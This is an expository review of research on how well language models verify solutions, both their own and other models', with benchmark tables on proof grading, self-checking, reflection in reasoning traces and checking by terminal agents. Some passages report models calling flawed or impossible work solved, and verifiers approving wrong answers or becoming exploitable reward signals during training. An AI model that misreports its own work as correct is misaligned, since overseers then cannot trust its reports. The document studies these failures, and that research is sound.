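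GPT-4o made a less visible mistake on the same problem. It stated that both numbers must be odd, missing the case where both people choose 2. Every later step followed correctly from that claim, and its answer was 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim and approved the solution, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's answer. Naik and colleagues saw newer verifiers fail in the same way, repeating a proof's faulty reasoning and judging the proof correct.

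A 2026 benchmark of university-level proofs shows a similar change in the kinds of mistakes that stronger models make. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed proofs of two models on 245 problems:

| Main fault in the proof | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy or misread problem | 48 | 41 |
| Unsupported assumption or misused theorem | 17 | 12 |
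| Faulty reasoning, such as a false claim or a leap | 81 | 26 |
| Incomplete or badly structured argument | 18 | 2 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| All failed proofs | 177 | 94 |

GPT-5.5 made about two thirds fewer reasoning errors than the smaller model and almost no structural ones, but it chose a wrong strategy or misread the problem nearly as often as the smaller model did. A proof with a wrong strategy can be sound at every step and still prove the wrong thing. The counts probably leave out some of the subtlest mistakes, because an automatic grader marked which proofs had failed, and it missed 15% of the flawed proofs in a separate set labeled by experts.

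These counts don't establish that strategic errors are the hardest to detect. When GPT-5.5 verified a different set of proofs, it accepted 112 flawed ones, of which 74 had a reasoning error and only 11 had a strategic error. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can avoid a kind of error in its own work and still overlook it in someone else's. That is plausible, but reasoning errors may have been the most common fault in the proofs GPT-5.5 checked, so we can't tell from these numbers which kind is easiest to miss.

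A polished structure can also mislead a grader. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader, built on OpenAI's o3, that sometimes gave high marks to solutions with all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. It misgraded 28.9% of o3's solutions, a higher share than for any other generator. This doesn't show that o3's mistakes were the subtlest, because the misgraded solutions include some that were marked too low, and because a model tends to be lenient towards its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found this leniency in all six verifiers it tested on medical images, even after adjusting for how hard each generator's errors were to catch.

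The length of a proof may also stop being a useful clue to whether it is correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compared the median length of all of a model's proofs with the median length of its correct ones. For many models, the correct proofs were noticeably shorter. For o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the two medians were almost the same, which the paper interprets as wrong proofs being about as long as right ones. But a model that is nearly always right would show the same pattern regardless of how long its few wrong proofs were.

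### Verifiers often solve the problem themselves

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. This helps when the verifier's answer is right, but a verifier with a wrong answer may reject a correct solution.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags match if he returns either of those two. The probability of a match is therefore 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o also counted six balls and two favourable choices, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

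GPT-4.1-mini was used to check how common this was in GPT-4o's written checks. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. The figure is rough because even an implicit claim about the right answer counted as a solution. Such mistakes don't explain most of the wrongful rejections.

Verifiers wrongly reject correct answers mostly on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites rejection rates for correct answers of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often ordinary chat models caught wrong answers.

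Some verifiers did worse than chance on hard logic questions. A possible explanation is that they solved each question themselves and accepted only answers that matched their own. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options and the generator's choice will match its own half the time. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5) / 2, or 25%, while guessing would give 50%. With ten options, it would score 44%, because wrong choices match less often.

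Verifiers must do more than compare answers, though. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a verifier that only compared the generator's answer with its own would accept a wrong one only if it had made the same mistake. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. It must either have shared most of those mistakes or, as with the primes, have followed the other model's argument instead of working the problem itself. Even when told to solve each problem before judging, it still caught fewer mistakes from stronger generators.

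### Does a better solver make a better verifier?

Across all the problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues, models that solved more were also better verifiers, as measured by balanced accuracy. The relationship depended on difficulty, which the researchers defined by how often the 15 models solved a problem on average. These are approximate figures for mathematics:

| Average solve rate of all models | Verifiers compared | Their own solve rates | Their balanced accuracy |
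|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | Both about 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Both nearly 100% | About 10 points apart |

On hard problems, verifiers that were better at solving were almost no better at judging. The researchers suggest that even the best verifiers solved too few of these problems to judge reliably.

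On medium problems, judging ability rose almost linearly with solving ability, but more slowly. In the table's example, the stronger model had 60% fewer failures as a solver but only about 17% fewer errors as a judge.

On fairly easy problems, which the models solved 80% to 90% of the time on average, small gains in solving came with large gains in judging once a verifier's own solve rate passed about 90%. This may be partly a ceiling effect. When two models can both solve nearly everything, their solve rates are almost the same, but their judging scores can still differ for other reasons, such as how well they notice subtle mistakes.

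Kong and colleagues made a closer comparison with newer models, which wrote proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and judged 91 proofs of the same problems. To get credit for rejecting a flawed proof, a model also had to give a sound reason. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Own proofs that passed | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Flawed proofs caught (TNR) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
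| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

Across the 11 models tested, skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with catching flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78) but only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21). The best provers tended to reject more valid proofs, which offset much of their advantage in catching flawed ones. On the full set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid ones, and the researchers attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error.

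Strong models can vary widely in how readily they object to flaws. Opus 4.8 wrote nearly as many good proofs as GPT-5.5 but caught far fewer flawed ones. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), which tests whether models reject problems that contradict themselves, found a similar difference. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 sound problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of 30 flawed problems while GPT-5.5 rejected 28. When the answer format included a field that encouraged models to report a flaw, Opus 4.8 rejected every flawed problem. At least on this test, Opus 4.8 had failed to reject flawed problems mostly because it didn't look for flaws or didn't report them.

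### What changes when the models reason at length

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode as verifiers. Like ordinary verifiers, both models accepted more correct answers on easier problems. The main difference was that they also caught more mistakes (a higher TNR) as problems got easier, a trend that appeared in all three subject areas but not with ordinary verifiers. This is probably because a thinking model more often finishes its own solution and relies on it, which helps most when that solution is right.

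Even with thinking, both verifiers still caught a smaller share of stronger generators' mistakes. The decline looks milder than for ordinary verifiers, since the rates in the heatmaps fall from high to middling rather than to low, but the paper doesn't give the average rates. Reasoning training has improved generators too, but this test used the same 15 generators as before, without extended thinking, so it shows what happens when only the verifier reasons at length.

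In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had three reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, generate solutions and then check their own and each other's. Claude was clearly the weakest generator, with only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct, and its mistakes were the easiest for all three models to catch.

Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's work, so Gemini's leniency towards itself can't fully explain this. A model's strength is only a rough guide to how hard its mistakes are to catch. The marking rules may also have affected the ranking. Steps that build on a mistake also count as wrong, so one obvious mistake can give a verifier several easy steps to reject, and Claude's solutions had the most steps.

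A verifier can score far lower on these newer models' solutions than on older models' solutions. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 58.0 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, where chat models wrote the solutions. On Hard2Verify it scored 2.5, locating the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. Hard2Verify's problems were also much harder, so the drop can't be attributed to the generators alone.

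### Testing a verifier on the mistakes it will meet

Filtering with a verifier helps most when the generator is fairly weak. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues found that, with strong generators, GPT-4o was little more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

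Repeating the check can't fully make up for a verifier's blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing one check. A wrong answer passes k checks by the same verifier with probability α^k, so the share of all wrong answers that pass every check is the average of α^k over those answers.

Suppose a verifier always accepts 20% of a generator's wrong answers, and each of the other 80% has a 30% chance of passing any one check. One check lets through 44% of the wrong answers and five checks let through about 20%, but more checks can't bring the rate below 20%. If the verifier always accepts 60% of a stronger generator's wrong answers, the limit is 60%. The paper therefore recommends measuring a verifier on mistakes made by the generator it will check, because artificial mistakes or another model's may not include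 the kinds the verifier always accepts.

Even that measurement can go out of date if the verifier supplies rewards during training, because the generator keeps changing. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a fixed process reward model became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. The paper also suggests that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a generator will produce bad work that the verifier rewards. It notes that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

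## Did reasoning training make models better at checking their own work?

Reasoning training made models better at judging other models' answers, but it seems to have done little to improve how well they check their own. Reasoning models catch and fix some of their mistakes while solving a problem, but they seldom change an answer once they have reached it.

Some studies of self-checking measure checking within a trace, which is part of solving the problem, as when a model writes "wait" and goes back over a step. Others give the model its finished answer in a new prompt and have it accept or reject that answer. Judging another model's answer works the same way, except that any mistakes in it are the other model's.

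### Thirty-seven models check themselves and each other

Lu and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Each verifier checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as a different size of Qwen3), and answers from other families. The researchers measured verifier gain, the rise in the share of correct answers when a verifier filters them. Self-checking gave the smallest gains and checking across families the largest. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones. They accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers than weaker solvers did, but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers.

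Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions, which had only the initial training on text, to see what post-training contributed. It raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families became less likely to reject their own right answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. Their gains from self-checking fell. Their gains from checking other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

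Lu and colleagues attribute these changes to reasoning training. Qwen3 is a better test of this claim than Qwen2.5, whose models are ordinary chat models that rarely check their work while solving problems. But Qwen3's post-training also taught the models to follow instructions and use the expected answer format, which base models often fail to do, so these skills may explain some of the changes.

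### A smaller gain can hide better checking

Verifier gain shrinks as the generator makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller gain from self-checking doesn't mean that training made the model a worse verifier.

The trained models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. A change in how many answers were wrong can't explain this, since the share doesn't depend directly on that number. But stronger generators' mistakes are generally harder to catch, which may account for some of the increase.

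The choice of measure also helps reconcile these results with those of Song and colleagues, who studied only base models. They found that the relative gap, which is the improvement from self-checking divided by the room for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute when the models wrote out their reasons before scoring an answer. The absolute improvement did not grow steadily. In one test of Qwen2 models, it was 0.6 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 2.8 for 1.5 billion, 2.0 for 7 billion and 2.1 for 72 billion. Lu and colleagues suggest that their results differ because Song and colleagues used older models. Lu and colleagues also report absolute gains, which Song and colleagues had not found to grow either.

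### Tests on the same answers

A cleaner test has a model check the same generator's answers before and after training. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, came close to this with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They trained it further with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) on hard mathematics problems until its accuracy stopped rising. The new version solved about 37% of test problems that the original had solved less than 20% of the time, and about 11% of those that the original had never solved in 32 attempts.

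The new version then wrote solutions, and either it or the original checked them. Rejected solutions went back for revision, for up to 20 rounds. Final accuracy was only slightly higher when the new version did the checking than when the original did. The extra training therefore improved solving a lot and checking a little, though the two aren't measured on a common scale. The original had already been through reasoning training, so the experiment shows the effect of more training rather than of the initial reasoning training.

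Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, started from small chat models instead. They gave three Qwen2.5 models 1,000 steps of RLVR on mathematics, then had them judge solutions by another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right, in percent:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | Change |
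|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | +4.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve self-checking. Their evidence is that the smallest model got better at solving problems during training but not at judging its own answers. Their table supports the conclusion less clearly, because the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much accuracy at self-checking from learning to solve problems as from training directly on judging, which added 5.0 points. Because the table reports only accuracy, some of these changes could come from a model accepting answers more or less readily.

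Reasoning models still improve little when they check and revise their own work without outside help. When the original Qwen3-8B both wrote and checked solutions to hard science questions, repeated checking and revision raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 2.1% on the hardest group and left it at about 11.5% on the next hardest. In mathematics, Wu and Raghunathan found that the scores the model gave its own solutions kept rising from round to round, but accuracy did not improve.

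Qwen3-8B's main weakness was in judging whether a solution was correct. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced its verdicts with the true ones, its written feedback raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points more than a message that said only that the solution appeared to be incorrect. So the model could often give useful feedback on a wrong solution once it knew the solution was wrong. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on another reasoning model, describes the same difficulty, saying that even models that produce high-quality work often can't judge reliably whether it is correct.

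### Sudoku, logic and trivia

Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on competition and grade-school mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on matrix multiplication, science, social science and common-sense questions. (Solving a 3SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables.) Models that checked their own work gained little on any of these tasks.

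Their explanation for Sudoku and 3SAT is that solving takes exponentially long while checking is quick. That is true of large puzzles, but these Sudoku grids had only 12 of 81 cells blank, and the 3SAT problems had at most eight variables and so at most 256 combinations. For puzzles this small, it probably matters more that the check is simple and explicit, such as looking for a repeated number in a row.

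A model also has to be able to do the check. Song and colleagues gave base models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen2-72B got 8.8% right, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. On trivia questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than one point for every size of Qwen2, since recognising the right fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

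### Do models favour answers like their own?

Models may accept too many of their own wrong answers because they judge the reasoning behind them to be correct. Lu and colleagues tested this with 12 models, using a separate text model to measure how similar any two models' solutions were. Verifiers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to their own. When the verifier and generator came from different model families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

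This pattern could also arise because two strong models write similar solutions, since both are often right, and a strong generator's mistakes are hard for anyone to catch. Lu and colleagues largely address this objection with a second analysis, which measured the probability each verifier assigned to a generator's text, relative to the average verifier. Among verifiers judging the same generator's answers, those that assigned the text a higher probability still accepted more of the wrong answers.

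A verifier may approve a similar model's wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when it solves the problem again, not necessarily because it favors familiar reasoning. Either explanation supports using a verifier from a different model family.

Reasoning models also did worse on their own work in DeltaBench, which tests how well models find faulty sections in long reasoning traces. He et al. report that R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces, and that QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also scored lower on their own. Leniency may not explain all of R1's drop, because its traces may have been hard for every critic. Only 3.1% of R1's errors were calculation errors, the kind most critics found easiest to spot, compared with 17.9% of QwQ's.

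### Have they already checked while solving?

Lu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning models gain little from a second pass because they have already checked their work. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which it can recognise 50, and any one check catches 80% of the recognisable ones. If the model doesn't check while solving, a second pass catches 40 mistakes. If it does, it has already fixed those 40, and a second pass catches only 8 of the remaining 60. The second pass's catch rate falls from 40% to 13%, even though the model's ability to check hasn't changed.

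As evidence, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. The families that check while solving gain least from checking again. But these are only four families, which differ in many other ways, and a keyword doesn't show that a check worked.

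The length limit may also have affected the comparison. Lu and colleagues stopped every output at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a marked final answer. Reasoning models are most likely to reach this limit on hard problems, where they also make the most mistakes. Discarding those attempts would leave fewer errors to find on a second pass.

### What checks within a trace achieve

Better evidence comes from studies that track what happens after each check. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another model to find every possible answer in each trace, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first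 answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A good check should leave a right answer alone, so the 90% figure is less bad than it sounds. The share of wrong answers that get fixed is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time and reflection adds 2.5 percentage points, reflection has fixed a net one in ten of the wrong answers, which is still a small gain for up to half of the tokens.

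Checks on intermediate results also mostly confirm them. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to classify the steps in traces from four reasoning models, separating "rethinking", where the model changes its approach, from "rechecking", where it goes over a result it already has. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks found no error. Interrupting the kinds of recheck that had seldom found errors before cut token use by up to 20.3% with little or no loss of accuracy, so many of the checks were unnecessary.

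Both studies found that models reflect more on easy problems, where there are fewer errors to catch, than on hard ones.

He and colleagues found a higher success rate, with about 32% of reflections useful. They used a looser definition, which counts a reflection as useful if it leads to the right answer, whether or not it changes anything.

The most favourable evidence concerns mistakes that models fix before they reach an answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee and colleagues mapped how the steps in a trace depend on each other and counted about 19 checks of recent steps per trace, compared with 6 of the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, a Gemini model judged 84% of the corrected statements to be right, compared with 64% of the originals. The corrected statements also led to a right final answer more often (20% compared with 5%).

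These corrections cut the error rate from 36% to 16%. But nearly two thirds of the statements the models went back to correct were already right, so a model's doubts are a weak guide to where its errors are. Its comments on its own steps are also a weak guide. Steps that drew a positive comment were right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for uncertain comments and 46% for negative ones.

Together, these studies give some support to the idea that reasoning models do their useful checking early. The models may have already caught many of the errors they can catch by the time they first state an answer, and later checks mostly repeat that answer.

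Training on reflective traces doesn't seem to teach models to correct wrong answers either. Kang and colleagues trained two chat models on traces cut off at the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better use of reflection for only 0.3. The gain from reflection may be small because even the traces cut at the first answer were all correct, so the longer ones contained few or no examples of a model recovering from a wrong answer.

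### Agents that can test their work

Self-checking works better when a model can run something. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each attempt, they recreated the computer's state at the point where the model first had a complete solution, then ran the official tests. This let them compare the conclusion of the model's own check with whether the solution worked.

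In one example, a model had to complete a proof in Coq, a language in which a program checks every step. Its first version failed to compile, the error message identified the faulty line, and the second version passed. The table gives results for some of the models, in percent:

| Model | First solution right | Final solution right | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
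| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 26.6 | 69.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 46.4 | 66.0 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 78.7 | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| Average of all ten | 31.9 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 49.4 |

The models checked their first solution in 99.5% of cases, although the basic instructions did not tell them to. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first solution and the last, far more than the 1.4 to 3.5 points that reflection added in mathematics. The comparison somewhat overstates how much checking helped the agents, because a model that expects to test its work may treat its first complete version as a draft.

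The stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors but repaired far more of those they found. GPT-5.5 missed half of its wrong first solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B missed 30%. This doesn't make Qwen3.5-9B a better checker, since it was wrong 88% of the time and many of its mistakes were probably obvious. When GPT-5.5 checked a solution and found no error, the solution was still wrong 36% of the time, even though the model had a computer to run tests on. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 70%.

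## Are the gains concentrated in tasks that a program can check?

The gains are partly concentrated in tasks that a program can check. Long reasoning has improved models' mathematics, where a program can mark the answers, far more than their writing. But many tasks with an answer key gained little because they don't need long reasoning, and reasoning does improve open-ended answers when training rewards them. In judging, the gains seem to depend more on how much reasoning a verdict takes than on whether a program could reach the same verdict.

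### Verifier's law

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a program that can check every answer. Such programs exist mainly for mathematics problems with short answers, code with tests, and puzzles with fixed rules. RLVR gives no reward for better essays or legal advice, so it should most improve tasks that a program can check.

In July 2025, Wei proposed a general version of this argument, which he called "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

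- Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 identical smaller ones. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so the problem has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this by generating and testing many candidates. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

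Wei supports the law by noting that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so the same pattern could appear even if AI had improved equally at everything.

### Mathematics against writing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, made the missing comparison by testing thinking and non-thinking models on two writing benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives the score without and with thinking, followed by the share of the gap to 100 that thinking removed:

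| Test | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 to 79.1 (4%) | 71.2 to 71.8 (2%) | 78.8 to 79.0 (1%) |
| HelloBench (writing) | 79.8 to 80.4 (3%) | 71.9 to 72.2 (1%) | 77.4 to 78.0 (3%) |
| MATH-500 | 88.2 to 97.5 (79%) | 86.8 to 96.4 (73%) | 92.2 to 98.8 (85%) |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 to 73.9 (65%) | 20.9 to 67.3 (59%) | 43.9 to 87.5 (78%) |

The writing shares are probably too low, because it may be impossible for any essay to score 100. But even if the highest possible WritingBench score were 85, thinking would have removed only 13% of Qwen3-30B's shortfall. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the Qwen3-8B column compares one model with thinking on and off, and the other two columns compare separately trained models.

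Thinking may have added so little to writing because the models hardly checked their work. Their reasoning traces show them checking answers and backtracking in mathematics, but mostly planning when writing. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reflection and revision, followed by reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.2. Reinforcement learning without the reflective examples reached 78.4, so more than half of the improvement may have come from that step alone.

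Legal work shows a more mixed pattern. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 850 questions in Chinese law, covering client consultations, case analysis and document drafting. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 50.3%, below the ordinary version's 55.7%. The thinking version also scored lower for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost the same for a 235-billion-parameter one, and 5 points higher for DeepSeek-V3.2.

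All four thinking versions were better at drafting documents, but the three from Qwen were worse at consultations, where a model has to ask the client for missing facts. Training on problems that include all the necessary facts may give a model little practice at asking for them.

Progress between generations was much larger. GPT-4o scored 35.8% on the same benchmark and GPT-5 scored 67.8%. Reasoning training is only one of many differences between those two models, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from it. But because most legal work has no answer key, the scores do show that large gains aren't limited to tasks a program can check.

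### An answer key is not enough

Many tasks with definite answers gain little from thinking. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas in which thinking brings little or no improvement. Simple factual questions often gain little, even though a program can mark them as easily as sums. Thinking usually does help with arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games.

The same is true of some tasks that involve editing or inspecting characters in text. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks that the model could already do nearly perfectly, which left little room for improvement.

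Results are also inconsistent on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one, worse in every comparison on another, and worse in most comparisons on the third.

These results are consistent with verifier's law. The law concerns how easily developers could train a model on a task, and they may never have trained these models on theory of mind. But the results rule out the simpler claim that reasoning models improve at whatever a program can check.

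### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

The strongest evidence against a narrow effect comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B's base version only on mathematics, in two ways. One used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, and the other had the model imitate worked solutions from a larger model. These are the average scores over four tests in each group:

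| Tests | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and factual accuracy | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the middle row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores in all three groups, while imitation lowered them in the last group. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods among more than 20 existing reasoning models. Developers made many small models by training on R1's traces, so those models' weaknesses outside mathematics may come from imitation rather than from reasoning training in general.

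The transfer is narrower than the averages suggest. Most of the gain in the middle row comes from planning questions, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, while the average of the other three tests rose from 36.6 to 46.2. Some of the planning gain may come from a base model learning to give its answer in the expected form. A program can also mark the answers to all 12 tests, so the experiment shows transfer from one checkable task to others and provides little evidence about essays or advice.

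Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested open-ended tasks in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* and found much weaker transfer. Several small models trained to reason about mathematics, including one trained by reinforcement learning, scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than models the researchers had trained to think about ordinary user requests. The gap is to be expected, since only the second group was trained on such requests.

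A more useful comparison in the same paper varies only whether the model thinks first, with the same training requests and reward. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences, so the method needed no answer key. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with thinking and 35.8 without. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 39.2 with thinking and 31.8 without. Creative writing improved by 1 to 3 points, but scores on a general-knowledge test, which has an answer key, fell by nearly 2 points for both models.

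Thinking can therefore help with tasks that no program can check, if something else supplies the reward. But the chat benchmarks also use models as judges, so some of the gain may come from learning what those judges score highly.

### Which judgments improved?

On JudgeBench, reasoning models gained most in coding and logic and least in knowledge. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, looked for a similar pattern in RewardBench's pairs of answers. They ran Qwen3-4B with thinking off, with thinking on, and with thinking off but with written marking criteria (a rubric). The scores are in percent:

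| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Errors removed by thinking | Thinking off, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 20% | 93.2 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 47% | 68.9 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 22% | 95.3 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 83% | 78.5 |

Thinking removed the largest share of errors in the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. But it also removed nearly half of the errors in Chat Hard, where the two answers differ subtly and there is often no short answer to check against. Thinking therefore helps with some judgments that a program couldn't make.

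For safety, by contrast, giving the judge a rubric that described what counts as a proper refusal removed 71% of the errors without any thinking. A judge can't derive a company's policy by reasoning harder, so it does better when it is given the policy.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, tried to relate a judge's gains directly to how much reasoning its verdicts require. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and made two judges from it, one by fine-tuning on example judgments and the other by reinforcement learning. They then compared both judges with human verdicts on five kinds of request. The gains below are in F1 points over the original model:

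| Kind of request | Verdicts that need reasoning | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 7% | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 12% | 8.4 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Search | 19% | 14.1 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Everyday tasks | 24% | 3.6 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 29% | 5.6 | 10.1 | 4.5 |

The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning grew by about 2 points for every 10-point rise in the share of verdicts that need reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that judging depends on reasoning. With only five categories, the trend is suggestive at best, and it concerns the difference between two training methods. Compared with the original model, the largest gains from reinforcement learning were in search and office work, where fewer verdicts need reasoning.

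The estimates of which verdicts need reasoning are also doubtful because they come from automatic ratings, which can be wrong. One rating classed the judgment of two proposed solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 as easy and gave x = 2 as correct. Substituting 2 makes the left side −20, not 0, and the only real solution is 4.

These ratings also don't measure whether a program could check the answer. Choosing between two sets of notes on American history got a higher rating for reasoning than the equation did, though a program could check only the equation.

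Better design can also improve judging on tasks that no simple program can check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other, and it almost never accepted a failed attempt. Two older judges wrongly accepted at least 45% and 22% of failures, and upgrading them to the new judge's underlying model helped only modestly.

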